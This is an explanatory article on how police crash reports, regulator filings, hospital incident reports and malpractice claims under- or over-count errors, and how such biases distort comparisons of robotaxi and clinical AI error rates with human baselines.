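# Biases in human error baselines drawn from lawsuits, crash statistics and incident reports

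## What is a human error baseline, and how can the records behind it mislead?

A human error baseline is the rate of human error against which researchers, companies and regulators compare an AI system's error rate. Most of the evidence on such baselines comes from driving and medicine. The AI systems in driving are robotaxis, or driverless taxis. Those in medicine are clinical AI, meaning software that reads scans, suggests diagnoses or screens patients before they see a doctor. In both fields, an AI's error rate means little on its own. For example, whether one crash per million miles is a good record depends on how often people crash on the same streets.

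In a typical claim from July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body that American car insurers fund. Its president concluded that, on a limited scale, the cars "are safer than human drivers". TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

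IIHS based the 4.06 rate on police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Police officers do not write crash reports to measure how often people err. If a driver scrapes a bollard and goes home without reporting it, the rate includes the miles driven but not the crash.

### Who files the records, and why

Four kinds of record supply most human baselines, and some of the AI figures too.

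Patients who believe careless treatment injured them can demand money from the doctor or hospital through a malpractice claim, and drivers whose cars are damaged in a crash can claim money from an insurer. *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024), a review of how to study missed, late and wrong diagnoses, notes that patients who were seriously harmed are more likely to file a malpractice claim than other patients. People without the money or knowledge to sue may never appear in the data. Some claims may also be false, made in the hope of a payout.

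A police crash report usually starts with a call from someone at the scene. American drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, though the figure varies by state. This rule sets a reporting threshold, which is the least serious event that a record is meant to include.

Hospitals run incident reporting systems, in which staff write up things that went wrong. "Incident reporting" is commonly a general term for such voluntary systems, according to *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer on AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hospitals use these systems to detect safety and quality problems, and a few informative reports may serve that purpose as well as a complete count.

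The fourth kind is the compulsory company filing. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its Standing General Order (SGO), which requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the number of named companies at 106. Individual motorists have no such duty. NHTSA collects the filings to spot defects and follow them up, and it calls the order "an early-warning mechanism". It also states that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies.

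People make the comparisons anyway because they often have no other data. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, regard this as a general failing in how people judge AI systems already in use. An incident log can give the regulator who ordered it accurate information and still not support a ranking, because a ranking requires the outcomes, exposure, conditions and data collection methods to match. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an error could have happened, such as miles driven or patients seen.

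### From event to statistic

An error becomes part of a rate only after someone notices it, someone reports it or sues, a clerk or reviewer classifies it, and an analyst counts it and divides the total by exposure. Along the way, real errors can be left out and entries that don't belong can be included.

Many human errors are never recorded. AHRQ PSNet observes that clinicians often do not recognise that an error has occurred, which is one reason why reviews of medical records find more errors than incident reports do. Wrong diagnoses are especially easy to miss. Hunter and colleagues point out that agreement among several clinicians can hide a wrong diagnosis, which may come to light only in retrospect or after a complaint. A robotaxi, by contrast, has sensors all round and a company watching the data, so even very minor collisions can be recorded. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo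 reported under the SGO, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither party's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and many human drivers would not stop after a collision that slight.

Not every company learns of its crashes so reliably. Driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, are mostly in privately owned cars. The manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and it can't report a crash it doesn't know about, even when the law requires a report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without, because it knows about more of them. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks late, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

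People who notice an error may still have reasons not to report it. Drivers keep quiet to protect their insurance premiums, among other reasons, and IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The share can be larger in hospitals. ECRI's *Event Reporting* cites a federal inspection which found that staff had left 86 per cent of events out of their incident systems. The inspectors' findings suggest that this was at least partly because staff were confused about which events they were supposed to report, rather than afraid of blame. AHRQ PSNet also records this confusion, and ECRI adds that doctors may believe reporting is not part of their job.

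Companies under the SGO have the opposite incentive, since failing to file puts the business at risk. The order counts media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits as notice of a crash, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, property damage of any amount was enough to require a report. NHTSA now sets a general threshold of $1,000 for less serious crashes, with exceptions where the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. A fall in filings after that date could therefore come from the new rule rather than from a change in how the cars drive.

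Classification can also distort a baseline, and its effects are harder to see from outside. The most basic decision is what counts as an error. Hunter and colleagues report that the United States has between 40,000 and 4 million diagnostic errors a year, depending on the definition. Crash records can mislead too, even on a detail as simple as towing. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared SGO filings with a national sample of police-reported crashes and found 791 crashes in which a truck towed only the automated car, against 159 in which one towed the other party's. Worse damage to the automated cars probably doesn't explain the difference, because they were disproportionately the stationary vehicle that was hit. Jang's explanation is that fleet operators retrieve any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage. If so, an analyst who treats towing as a sign of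 a serious crash is partly measuring the company's recovery policy.

The wording of a record can mislead in a similar way. Operators write the crash narratives in the SGO files, and Jang used a language model to determine from those narratives which vehicle had struck which. The recorded points of contact showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them.

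Mistakes in the last step, counting and dividing, can change the answer by as much as mistakes in any earlier step. Jang began with 3,773 filings and ended with 2,668 distinct incidents, after removing superseded versions, duplicate reports, crashes in parking lots and cases where nobody could verify that the automation was on. Counting every filing would have inflated the total by 41 per cent. The denominator is often missing because companies do not have to disclose their mileage. Waymo discloses it voluntarily and others do not, so IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

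The numerator and denominator also have to use the same unit. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles that crashes, whereas national summaries usually count crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In *RAVE Checklist*, a set of recommendations from researchers in industry, insurance and academia, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) note that the American rate of crashed vehicles is 1.8 times the rate of crashes. If an analyst compares a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate, an automated fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers will look nearly twice as dangerous.

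### The arithmetic of capture

All these losses and additions fit into one line:

**recorded rate = (true rate × capture rate) + false entries**

The capture rate is the share of real errors or crashes that end up in the record. Under-reporting means a capture rate below 100 per cent, either because nobody noticed some events or because nobody reported them. False entries are duplicates, unfounded allegations and events that do not meet the definition in use. They are expressed per unit of exposure.

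When false entries are few, the last term drops out, and dividing the AI's line by the human one gives:

**recorded AI-to-human ratio = true ratio × (AI capture rate ÷ human capture rate)**

Suppose that people and an AI system both make 4 errors per million miles. If the human record includes only 40 per cent of those errors, it shows 1.6 per million. If the AI record includes all of them, it shows 4, so the AI appears to make 2.5 times as many errors as people even though the actual rates are equal. If instead the human record included every error and the AI record only 40 per cent, the AI would appear to make 60 per cent fewer errors than people.

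| True rate, human | True rate, AI | Human capture | AI capture | Recorded rate, human | Recorded rate, AI | Recorded ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 40% | 100% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, an AI that makes 60 per cent fewer errors than people appears to make just as many, so a regulator who relied on the records would forgo that reduction. The row above it shows that low capture doesn't distort the ratio if it is equally low for people and the AI. It still shrinks the absolute numbers, so two records that each miss most errors can give the right percentage reduction but badly understate how many errors the AI would prevent.

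Under the second formula, the side with the fuller record looks worse than it should. Comparing raw SGO filings with raw police reports therefore makes human drivers look better than they should. In medicine, the bias can go either way. If specialists check every output of a diagnostic program and the figure for doctors comes from malpractice claims, the doctors look better than they are. If the figure for doctors comes from a careful review of patient records and the program's errors are counted only from complaints that reach its maker, the program looks better than it is.

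Sometimes it is enough to know the direction of the bias. If an AI's errors are recorded more fully than humans' and its error rate is still lower, the AI is probably safer by more than the figures suggest. Where some bias is likely to remain, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test how far the result depends on their assumptions, or else to choose assumptions that understate the automated system's safety. A low AI rate from an incomplete record doesn't justify the same confidence until someone has measured how much is missing.

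*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues that compared 42 Californian collision reports from 2014 to 2016 with national crash data for 2015, and put self-driving cars at 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile. California required companies to report damage of any amount, which biased the comparison against self-driving cars. But unrecorded human crashes alone cannot explain a gap that large. Even the low figure of 15 would require the national data to hold fewer than 7 per cent of human crashes. The rest of the gap must have another source, perhaps contacts too slight for any motorist to call a crash, or cars that really did drive badly at the time.

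False entries need separate treatment because they add to the recorded rate, whereas capture multiplies it. In the first row of the table, a 41 per cent surplus like the one Jang removed would raise the AI's recorded rate from 4 to about 5.6 and the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5. False entries distort the rate more as a system improves. If the true rate falls to 0.4 per million while false entries hold steady at 0.4, half of the recorded entries are false and the AI appears twice as dangerous as it is.

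A capture rate is also an average over events of different kinds. A record might hold 90 per cent of injury crashes and 30 per cent of minor ones. If a quarter of human crashes and a tenth of the AI's injure someone, the record holds 45 per cent of human crashes but only 36 per cent of the AI's. The comparison then favours the AI, even though the same rules apply to both.

More data fixes none of this. If each side in the first row drives 100 million miles, the records hold 160 human crashes and 400 AI crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in those counts, puts the ratio of AI to human crashes between about 2.1 and 3.0. At 10 billion miles each, the interval narrows to between 2.45 and 2.55. The true ratio is 1, so the extra miles only make the wrong answer look more certain. Waymo publishes intervals of this kind for its own comparison with human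 drivers. For injury crashes, it first raises the human rate to allow for unreported ones. It says that an interval for that adjustment is not straightforward to compute, because the estimate comes from several sources, and that under-reporting may differ from city to city. Its published intervals therefore allow for chance variation in the counts but not for uncertainty in the capture rate.

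## How many human errors never reach the records?

To measure a capture rate, researchers need a second way of finding the events that a record missed. For road crashes, they have telephoned households, put recording equipment in cars and matched police files to hospital files. For hospitals, they have read patients' charts and then checked whether staff had reported the harm. The estimated capture rate is 100 per cent for fatal American crashes but only 14 per cent for harm to patients in American hospitals. Even for one kind of event, the estimate can double depending on the method used.

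### What American police files leave out

The corrections for unreported crashes that robotaxi researchers use most come from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, an NHTSA report by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). They estimated that police records lacked 7.5 million of the 14.2 million crashes in 2019, including 59.7 per cent of those that only damaged property and 31.9 per cent of those that injured someone.

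Waymo cites the report for two different figures for unreported property damage, 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another. The regulator's summary table gives 59.7 per cent for both crashes and damaged vehicles, so the first figure is right and 69.7 looks like a typing error. Anyone who copied it would overestimate the crash rate. Analysts correct a recorded rate by dividing it by the share of crashes that are recorded, which means multiplying by about 2.5 if 59.7 per cent of crashes are missing and by 3.3 if 69.7 per cent are. The error does not affect Waymo's own injury comparison, which uses the 32 per cent figure.

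| Event | Share missing from police files | Multiply the recorded number by |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with property damage only | 59.7% | 2.5 |
| Crash with any injury | 31.9% | 1.5 |
| Person with a minor injury | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Person with a moderate injury | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| Person with a serious injury | 6.3% | 1.1 |
| Person with a severe, critical or fatal injury | 0% | 1.0 |

NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) estimates that 35.6 per cent of damage-only crashes and 15.4 per cent of injury crashes were not reported to police. Both shares are far below Blincoe and colleagues' estimates. In late 2009 and early 2010, a research firm working for the agency telephoned households and asked about crashes in the previous 12 months. The interviewers screened 32,734 people and collected details of 2,299 crashes, and the firm weighted the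 answers to match the population.

For property damage, unreported cases can be estimated by comparing insurers' records with police files. Blincoe and colleagues did this for 2010, using the method of an earlier calculation. Insurers' records implied 16.9 million claims for damaged vehicles whose owners were unhurt, against 11.2 million in the survey, and the analysts used the insurers' figure. Survey respondents had reported 78.8 per cent of such cases to their insurer, so the analysts scaled 16.9 million up to 21.5 million damaged vehicles. Police files held 8.7 million of them, or about 40 per cent.

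According to the survey, drivers told the police about 13.8 million of the 21.5 million vehicles. The analysts assumed that in 5.1 million of these cases the police heard about the crash but wrote no report, perhaps because the damage fell below the local reporting threshold. If so, police practice accounts for about two-fifths of the vehicles missing from the records.

The estimate that 15.4 per cent of injury crashes go unreported has a weaker basis, because the survey found only 77 such crashes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 19.8 per cent. The survey also implied that 6.4 million people were injured in a year, while police files held about 3 million. Some respondents may have told an officer they were fine and felt pain later. The analysts reclassified the 2.4 million who never sought treatment as uninjured and treated the remaining gap as unreported injuries,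 so they estimated that about 24 per cent of injured people were missing from police records. Counting those 2.4 million as injured would have raised the estimate to more than half.

Blincoe and colleagues raised the unreported share from 24 to 32 per cent by multiplying the unreported injuries by 1.51. They did this to allow for other people in the vehicle, because the survey had detailed injuries only for the person on the telephone. They give the same figure, 31.9 per cent, for injured people and for injury crashes, but the two shares could differ, since a crash that hurts four people is presumably more likely to bring the police than a crash that hurts one. The 32 per cent is a reasonable estimate, but it depends on several judgements and has no published margin of error.

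Recording equipment in cars gives a much higher estimate of unreported minor crashes. Blanco and colleagues (2016) used data from instrumented cars on ordinary trips and estimated that 84 per cent of damage-only crashes above a $1,500 threshold had no police report. Their method doesn't depend on anyone remembering a minor crash or making an insurance claim. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo researchers, uses this estimate as a second correction alongside the regulator's. Applying it multiplies the recorded rate by 6.25, which makes the human baseline for minor crashes two and a half times as high as under the regulator's correction.

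### Which crashes go missing

In the telephone survey, people gave slight vehicle damage as the reason for not reporting 53 per cent of unreported crashes, and slight injuries for another 16 per cent. The median repair bill for damage-only crashes was $723 for those not reported to the police and $1,784 for those reported. Damage-only crashes were also more likely to be reported when another driver was involved. Single-vehicle crashes made up 39 per cent of the unreported ones, compared with 15 per cent of the reported ones.

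Very few respondents said they had kept quiet because they lacked a licence or insurance, but the researchers suspected that some were too embarrassed to admit that reason.

About 40 per cent of the unreported damage-only crashes happened in parking lots or driveways, compared with 14 per cent of the reported ones. NHTSA's definition of a traffic crash excludes crashes on some of this private property, so part of the apparent under-reporting is a difference in scope. Jang removed parking-lot crashes from the robotaxi filings. If an analyst comparing robotaxis with human drivers did the same and then applied the 60 per cent correction to the human figures, the comparison would include such crashes only for humans.

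Injured pedestrians were also much less likely than injured drivers to appear in a police report. In the survey, 49 per cent of the pedestrians said the crash had gone unreported, compared with 10 per cent of the drivers. Only 53 pedestrians answered the question, so the exact share is uncertain, but researchers in other countries have found similar gaps with larger samples.

### Matching police files to hospital files

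Those researchers took lists of people treated in hospital after road crashes and looked for each person in the police files, usually by comparing details such as age, date and place. Rafe and Das (2026) summarise the main results in *Counting the Uncounted*.

| Place | Whom the researchers looked for | Share found in police records |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | People injured in road crashes | About a third |
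| France | 59,714 road casualties | 37.7% |
| New Zealand | Vehicle occupants in hospital | Fewer than two-thirds |
| Scotland | Road casualties admitted to hospital | 55% |
| Hong Kong | People in crashes that required hospital care | 57.5% to 59.9% |
| Hyderabad | Outpatients with non-fatal injuries | 2.3% |

The New Zealand researchers found that the share of injured people who appeared in police records varied with their age, the severity of the injury and the length of the hospital stay. In Hong Kong, police records included only about a third of injured children and cyclists. Rafe and Das report that underreporting is concentrated among vulnerable road users in several countries. If American police files have this pattern, a single correction for all injury crashes would raise the human crash rate too little for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, making human drivers look safer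 around them than they are.

The Scottish and New Zealand results also cast doubt on the zeros in the American table. People admitted to hospital rarely have trivial injuries, yet police in both countries missed more than a third of them. Blincoe and colleagues based their figures for severe injuries on a survey with only 77 unreported injury crashes, too few to detect rare cases. They also note that hospital data contain far more injured motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists than the police estimates do. Scanlon and colleagues do not correct the human rate for serious-injury crashes. If American police miss some of these crashes, that rate makes human drivers look safer than they are.

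A failed match does not always mean a missing report, because a misspelt name or a wrong date can prevent two records of the same person from being linked. Some of the gap in the table is probably due to such clerical errors. Rafe and Das cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 54 linkage studies in which match rates varied widely, and in which age, sex, crash type and road layout all predicted whether a record was matched.

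Even when police report a crash, they may not record an injury. Officers have no medical training and may never examine the victim. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 26 per cent of the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom American police recorded as uninjured were hurt.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture estimation can estimate how many people appear in neither of two files, which matching the files cannot reveal. Biologists use it to count wild animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

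Suppose a city's police list 600 people injured in crashes in a year, its hospitals list 500, and 300 people are on both lists. The police therefore recorded 60 per cent of the people on the hospital list. If they were just as likely to record injured people who never went to hospital, their 600 names are 60 per cent of everyone injured, and the total is 1,000. The two lists together name 800 different people, which leaves 200 on neither.

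**estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both**

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, so that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list. Rafe and Das, citing a 1995 review by Hook and Regal, say these two assumptions fail most often. Road crashes violate both, because a bad crash tends to bring the police and an ambulance, while a mild one may bring neither.

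The error can be large. Imagine that 1,000 people are injured, 200 of them badly and 800 slightly. Police and hospitals each list 90 per cent of the badly injured and 20 per cent of the slightly injured, and within each group the lists are independent. Each list then has 340 names, of which 194 are on both, and the formula gives a total of 596. It has lost four people in ten. Applied to each group separately, it gives the right answers:

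- badly injured: 180 × 180 ÷ 162 = 200
- slightly injured: 160 × 160 ÷ 32 = 800

Analysts can reduce the error by splitting the data by severity, age or type of road user. But they can only split by factors that both lists record, which don't include a driver's readiness to call the police.

Other failures make the estimate too high by shrinking the overlap between the lists. This happens when people who settle through one channel avoid the other, or when clerks miss matches. In the first example, if clerks fail to link 50 of the 300 people on both lists, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

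The American telephone survey allows a rare check on capture-recapture because it also covered crashes that people had reported to nobody. Of every 100 damage-only crashes, respondents had reported about 58.4 to both the police and an insurer, 20.4 only to the insurer, 5.8 only to the police and 15.3 to neither. Capture-recapture based on just the police and insurer lists would have put the last group at 20.4 × 5.8 ÷ 58.4, or about 2, which is less than a seventh of the survey's figure. People who think a dent isn't worth reporting to one apparently tend not to report it to the other. When both lists over-represent serious crashes, a capture-recapture total is best read as a minimum.

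### Why one correction does not fit every city

The 60 and 32 per cent figures are national, but robotaxis operate in particular cities. Local rates probably differ, if only because states have different reporting rules. According to the state thresholds Blincoe and colleagues compiled, a damage-only crash becomes reportable at $300 in Arizona, $500 in Georgia, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania requires a report of such a crash only if a vehicle needs towing, and Colorado, Indiana and Maryland don't require one.

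Reporting also varies between police forces within a state. According to Scanlon and colleagues, some Californian agencies send the state database only some of their crashes that caused only property damage, or none. The researchers could not establish whether Los Angeles and San Francisco send all of theirs. A correction for underreporting by a typical American police force would be too small for a city whose police report only crashes that injure or kill someone.

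Corrections for underreporting are more reliable for injury crashes, but the local rate of underreporting still matters. Suppose a city's police record 2 injury crashes per million miles and an AI system has 2.6, all of them recorded. With the national correction, the human rate becomes 2.9 and the AI appears about 12 per cent safer. If the city's police miss only 15 per cent of injury crashes, the human rate is 2.35 and the AI is about 10 per cent more dangerous. If they miss half, the human rate is 4 and the AI is 35 per cent safer.

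Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both figures include the same national correction for underreporting. San Francisco's denser streets probably explain much of the difference, but it also reflects any difference in how fully police in the two cities record injuries, which a uniform correction can't remove.

The correction also depends on how severe local crashes are. Police are more likely to miss minor injuries than serious ones, so a city with slow traffic and mostly minor crashes would need a larger correction than a county with fast rural roads, even if officers in both followed the same rules.

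### Incident reports against patients' charts

In hospitals, the best check on incident reports comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). Its reviewers identified harm among a sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They then asked each hospital whether it had a record of the same events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that incident reports captured 14 per cent of these events. The 86 per cent failure rate that ECRI cites comes from this report.

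The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and that hospitals supplied information on 266 of the events. Hospitals had not captured 49 per cent of these, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16 per cent, which leaves 35 per cent definitely captured.

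TechTarget treats the fall from 86 to 49 per cent as an improvement. Some of it may be, but the later study used a looser definition of capture. In 2012 the inspectors asked about incident reports. HHS OIG's later study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted an event as captured if any other surveillance system had picked it up. According to OR Manager (2025), hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records by hand, which is close to what the inspectors were doing. Voluntary reports alone must therefore have caught fewer events than the headline figure suggests. The inspectors' own descriptions of the results differ. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes them crediting a decade of safety investment with likely progress, while HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page calls the results similar to those of more than ten years earlier.

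Even fewer events reach the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* follows the 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and hospitals reported 5 of those 15. A human error baseline drawn from those outside reports would therefore include 5 of the 266 events, or about 2 per cent.

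### Why staff do not report

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said 61 per cent of all harm events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. *The OIG on incident reporting beyond the headlines* quotes the inspectors' conclusion that staff commonly connect incident reports with medical errors. Harm that involved no visible mistake therefore tended to go unreported.

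The reasons had changed little by the later study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* says staff regarded 46 per cent of the missed events as known complications or side effects rather than harm. In 20 per cent, staff found it hard to distinguish the harm from the patient's disease. Other events did not meet the hospital's own criteria, and several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death.

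The inspectors' 14 per cent figure covers harm from medical care, which can occur without error, as when a correctly prescribed drug harms a patient. Multiplying a hospital's incident reports by seven would therefore give a rough total of harm events, but not the number of human errors. Some reported events and many unreported ones involved no error, and errors that did no harm were not counted.

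An analyst of hospital errors can't assume, as road researchers do, that restricting the comparison to the worst outcomes removes most under-reporting. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) notes that staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events" in the inspectors' sample. These are grave failures, such as surgery on the wrong body part, that health officials say should never happen. In the later study, OR Manager reports, hospitals missed lasting and temporary harm at similar rates and were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other kinds of harm.

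According to Health Data Management's *Survey*, the hospital administrators in the 2012 study acknowledged that incident systems give incomplete information about how often events occur. They kept using the systems because they valued staff accounts of what had happened.

### When more reports mean better reporting

The two federal studies also show that the number of reports can change without a matching change in harm. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008 and 25 per cent in October 2018. If each harmed patient suffered one event and the capture rates of 14 and 35 per cent are comparable, hospitals would have recorded about 38 events per 1,000 patients in the first month and 88 in the second, even though harm fell slightly. A hospital that introduced diagnostic software between those dates and judged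 it by recorded events might have wrongly concluded that the software increased harm.

Publicity can also change how many errors staff report. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* (Hussain, Cooper and colleagues, 2019), a study of incident reports from England and Wales, warns that campaigns and safety alerts often influence what staff report. A month of posters about hip fractures may lead to more reports of missed hip fractures with no change in how well doctors read X-rays.

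Their data also show that incident reports are a poor way to count wrong diagnoses. In the national database of 13 million reports, staff had labelled 5,412 from 2013 to 2015 as diagnostic errors in emergency departments. The researchers read them all and confirmed 2,288. They excluded the rest, mostly because the reports had too little detail or were about something else. A raw count would therefore have been more than twice the confirmed total, but the researchers say the true number of errors is higher than they found.

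Of the confirmed cases, 86 per cent were delayed diagnoses and 14 per cent were wrong ones. None was a missed diagnosis, which the researchers defined as a complaint that nobody ever explained. Fractures made up 44 per cent. Hussain and colleagues could not say whether a condition appeared often because emergency doctors were prone to misdiagnose it or because it was common. Fractures may also appear often because a second look at an X-ray reveals the mistake. Errors that staff never discover may still surface if a patient learns of them and sues, though many patients never do.

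## What do malpractice claims reveal about how often doctors err?

Malpractice claims are a poor measure of how often doctors err, because few patients injured by negligence (care below the standard expected of a competent practitioner) ever file one. In two American studies that traced claims back to patients' charts, fewer than 3 in 100 of these patients had filed a claim. Most of the claims came from patients in whose charts the researchers found no negligence.

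### Matching claims to patients' charts

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined hospital care in New York State in 1984. *Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, 1991) reports that nurses and records analysts first screened a sample of charts for signs of trouble. Two physicians then independently read each suspicious chart and judged whether medical care had injured the patient and whether it was negligent. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) searched statewide malpractice data for claims by the same patients.

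The researchers found 47 malpractice claims among 30,195 patients. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 (2.9 per cent) had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent all the state's hospital patients, the researchers estimated the share at 1.53 per cent. This estimate is rough because so few patients claimed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 3.2 per cent.

Across the state, the researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. Localio and colleagues warned that this ratio overstates the chance that a negligently injured patient made a claim. It would mean that 13 per cent of these patients claimed only if every claim came from one of them, and in the sample just 8 of the 47 did. If the same proportion held statewide, about 600 of the 3,570 claims concerned negligent injuries, or one for every 45 such injuries.

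New Yorkers sued their doctors unusually often, so the result might not have held elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 charts of patients who left hospital in 1992. Reviewers found 161 negligent injuries, and 97 per cent of those patients had not sued. The researchers matched 18 claims to patients in the sample. Reviewers found no negligence in 14 of them, and no injury from medical care in 10 of those 14. The other four claims followed negligent injuries in Utah. None of the 109 negligently injured patients in the Colorado sample had claimed.

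Medical charts showed negligent injuries in 1.0 per cent of hospital stays in New York, 0.9 per cent in Utah and 0.8 per cent in Colorado. Malpractice claims differed much more, with 14 per 100 physicians a year in New York and about 7 in Utah and Colorado. Comparing claims alone would have made New York's doctors seem twice as careless as those in the other two states.

In these studies, roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of negligent injuries led to claims. By comparison, hospital incident reports captured 14 per cent of harm, and American police files captured 68 per cent of injury crashes. Correcting for a capture rate of 1.53 per cent would mean multiplying by 65. The confidence interval from Utah and Colorado, 0.1 to 4.9 per cent, allows any multiplier from about 20 to 1,000. Even if the capture rate were known precisely, it would be wrong to multiply the total number of claims, because that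 total includes claims without negligence.

### Why most claims are false positives

Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, showed that patients don't sue almost at random, even if most claims involve no negligence. They compared a malpractice claim to a positive result on a screening test, and a negligent injury to the disease. When a disease is rare, even a good test flags mostly healthy people, because there are so many more of them.

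The counts from the two matching studies show how this works:

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a negligent injury | 280 | 161 |
| Of these, made a claim | 8 (2.9%) | 4 (2.5%) |
| All other patients | 29,915 | 14,539 |
| Of these, made a claim | 39 (0.13%) | 14 (0.10%) |
| Negligently injured patients' chance of claiming, relative to others | 22 times | 26 times |
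| Share of claims that followed a negligent injury | 17% | 22% |

In New York, negligently injured patients were 22 times as likely to file a malpractice claim as other patients. But the other patients outnumbered them by more than 100 to 1, and so filed five times as many claims. Mello and Hemenway put the average difference in likelihood at more than 20 times.

They conclude that even a large fall in negligence would barely reduce the number of claims at an average hospital. If the doctors in the New York sample had injured half as many patients through negligence, and everyone else had claimed at the same rate, the expected number of claims would have fallen from 47 to about 43. With no negligent injuries, it would have been about 39, a fall of 16 per cent.

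If a hospital introduced diagnostic software that prevented every negligent injury, its claims might fall by only 16 per cent, because most claims in the record here did not arise from negligent injuries. The hospital might not even notice the drop, since a count of 47 claims typically varies by about 7 through chance alone.

### How many of those claims were really groundless?

The arithmetic depends on whether the reviewers judged the other 39 New York claims correctly, which Baker (2005) doubts in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*. Baker considers the finding that few injured patients file claims well supported, because researchers using very different methods have confirmed it, but argues that the finding that most claims lack a basis rests on "a small and precarious empirical base".

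The reviewers could miss negligence outside the hospital because they read only hospital records. If a doctor at an outpatient clinic overlooks a tumour and a hospital later treats the cancer correctly, the hospital chart shows only good care. The Harvard team acknowledged this problem and calculated how much such doubtful cases could matter. *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions* quotes the calculation, which identifies 17 claims that reviewers might have wrongly cleared. In five, the patient alleged a failure to diagnose, but the first screening had not flagged the chart. In most of the others, one physician had seen negligence or an injury from treatment and the other had not. If all 17 involved negligence, the share of claims with a sound basis would rise from 17 per cent to about half.

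Even then, claims would be a poor count of errors. Adding the 17 patients to both the claimants and the injured gives 25 claims from 297 negligently injured patients, or 8 per cent. The reviewers presumably also missed similar errors among the thousands of patients who never claimed. Counting those patients would add to the injured but not to the claimants, which would lower the percentage.

There is also some evidence that the reviewers were mostly right. The Utah and Colorado researchers cite a ten-year follow-up of the Harvard study, in which the reviewers' judgments of negligence agreed closely with insurers' later expert assessments in all but 3 of 46 litigated cases. But insurers have an interest in finding that their doctors did nothing wrong, so their agreement is weaker support than a neutral expert's would be.

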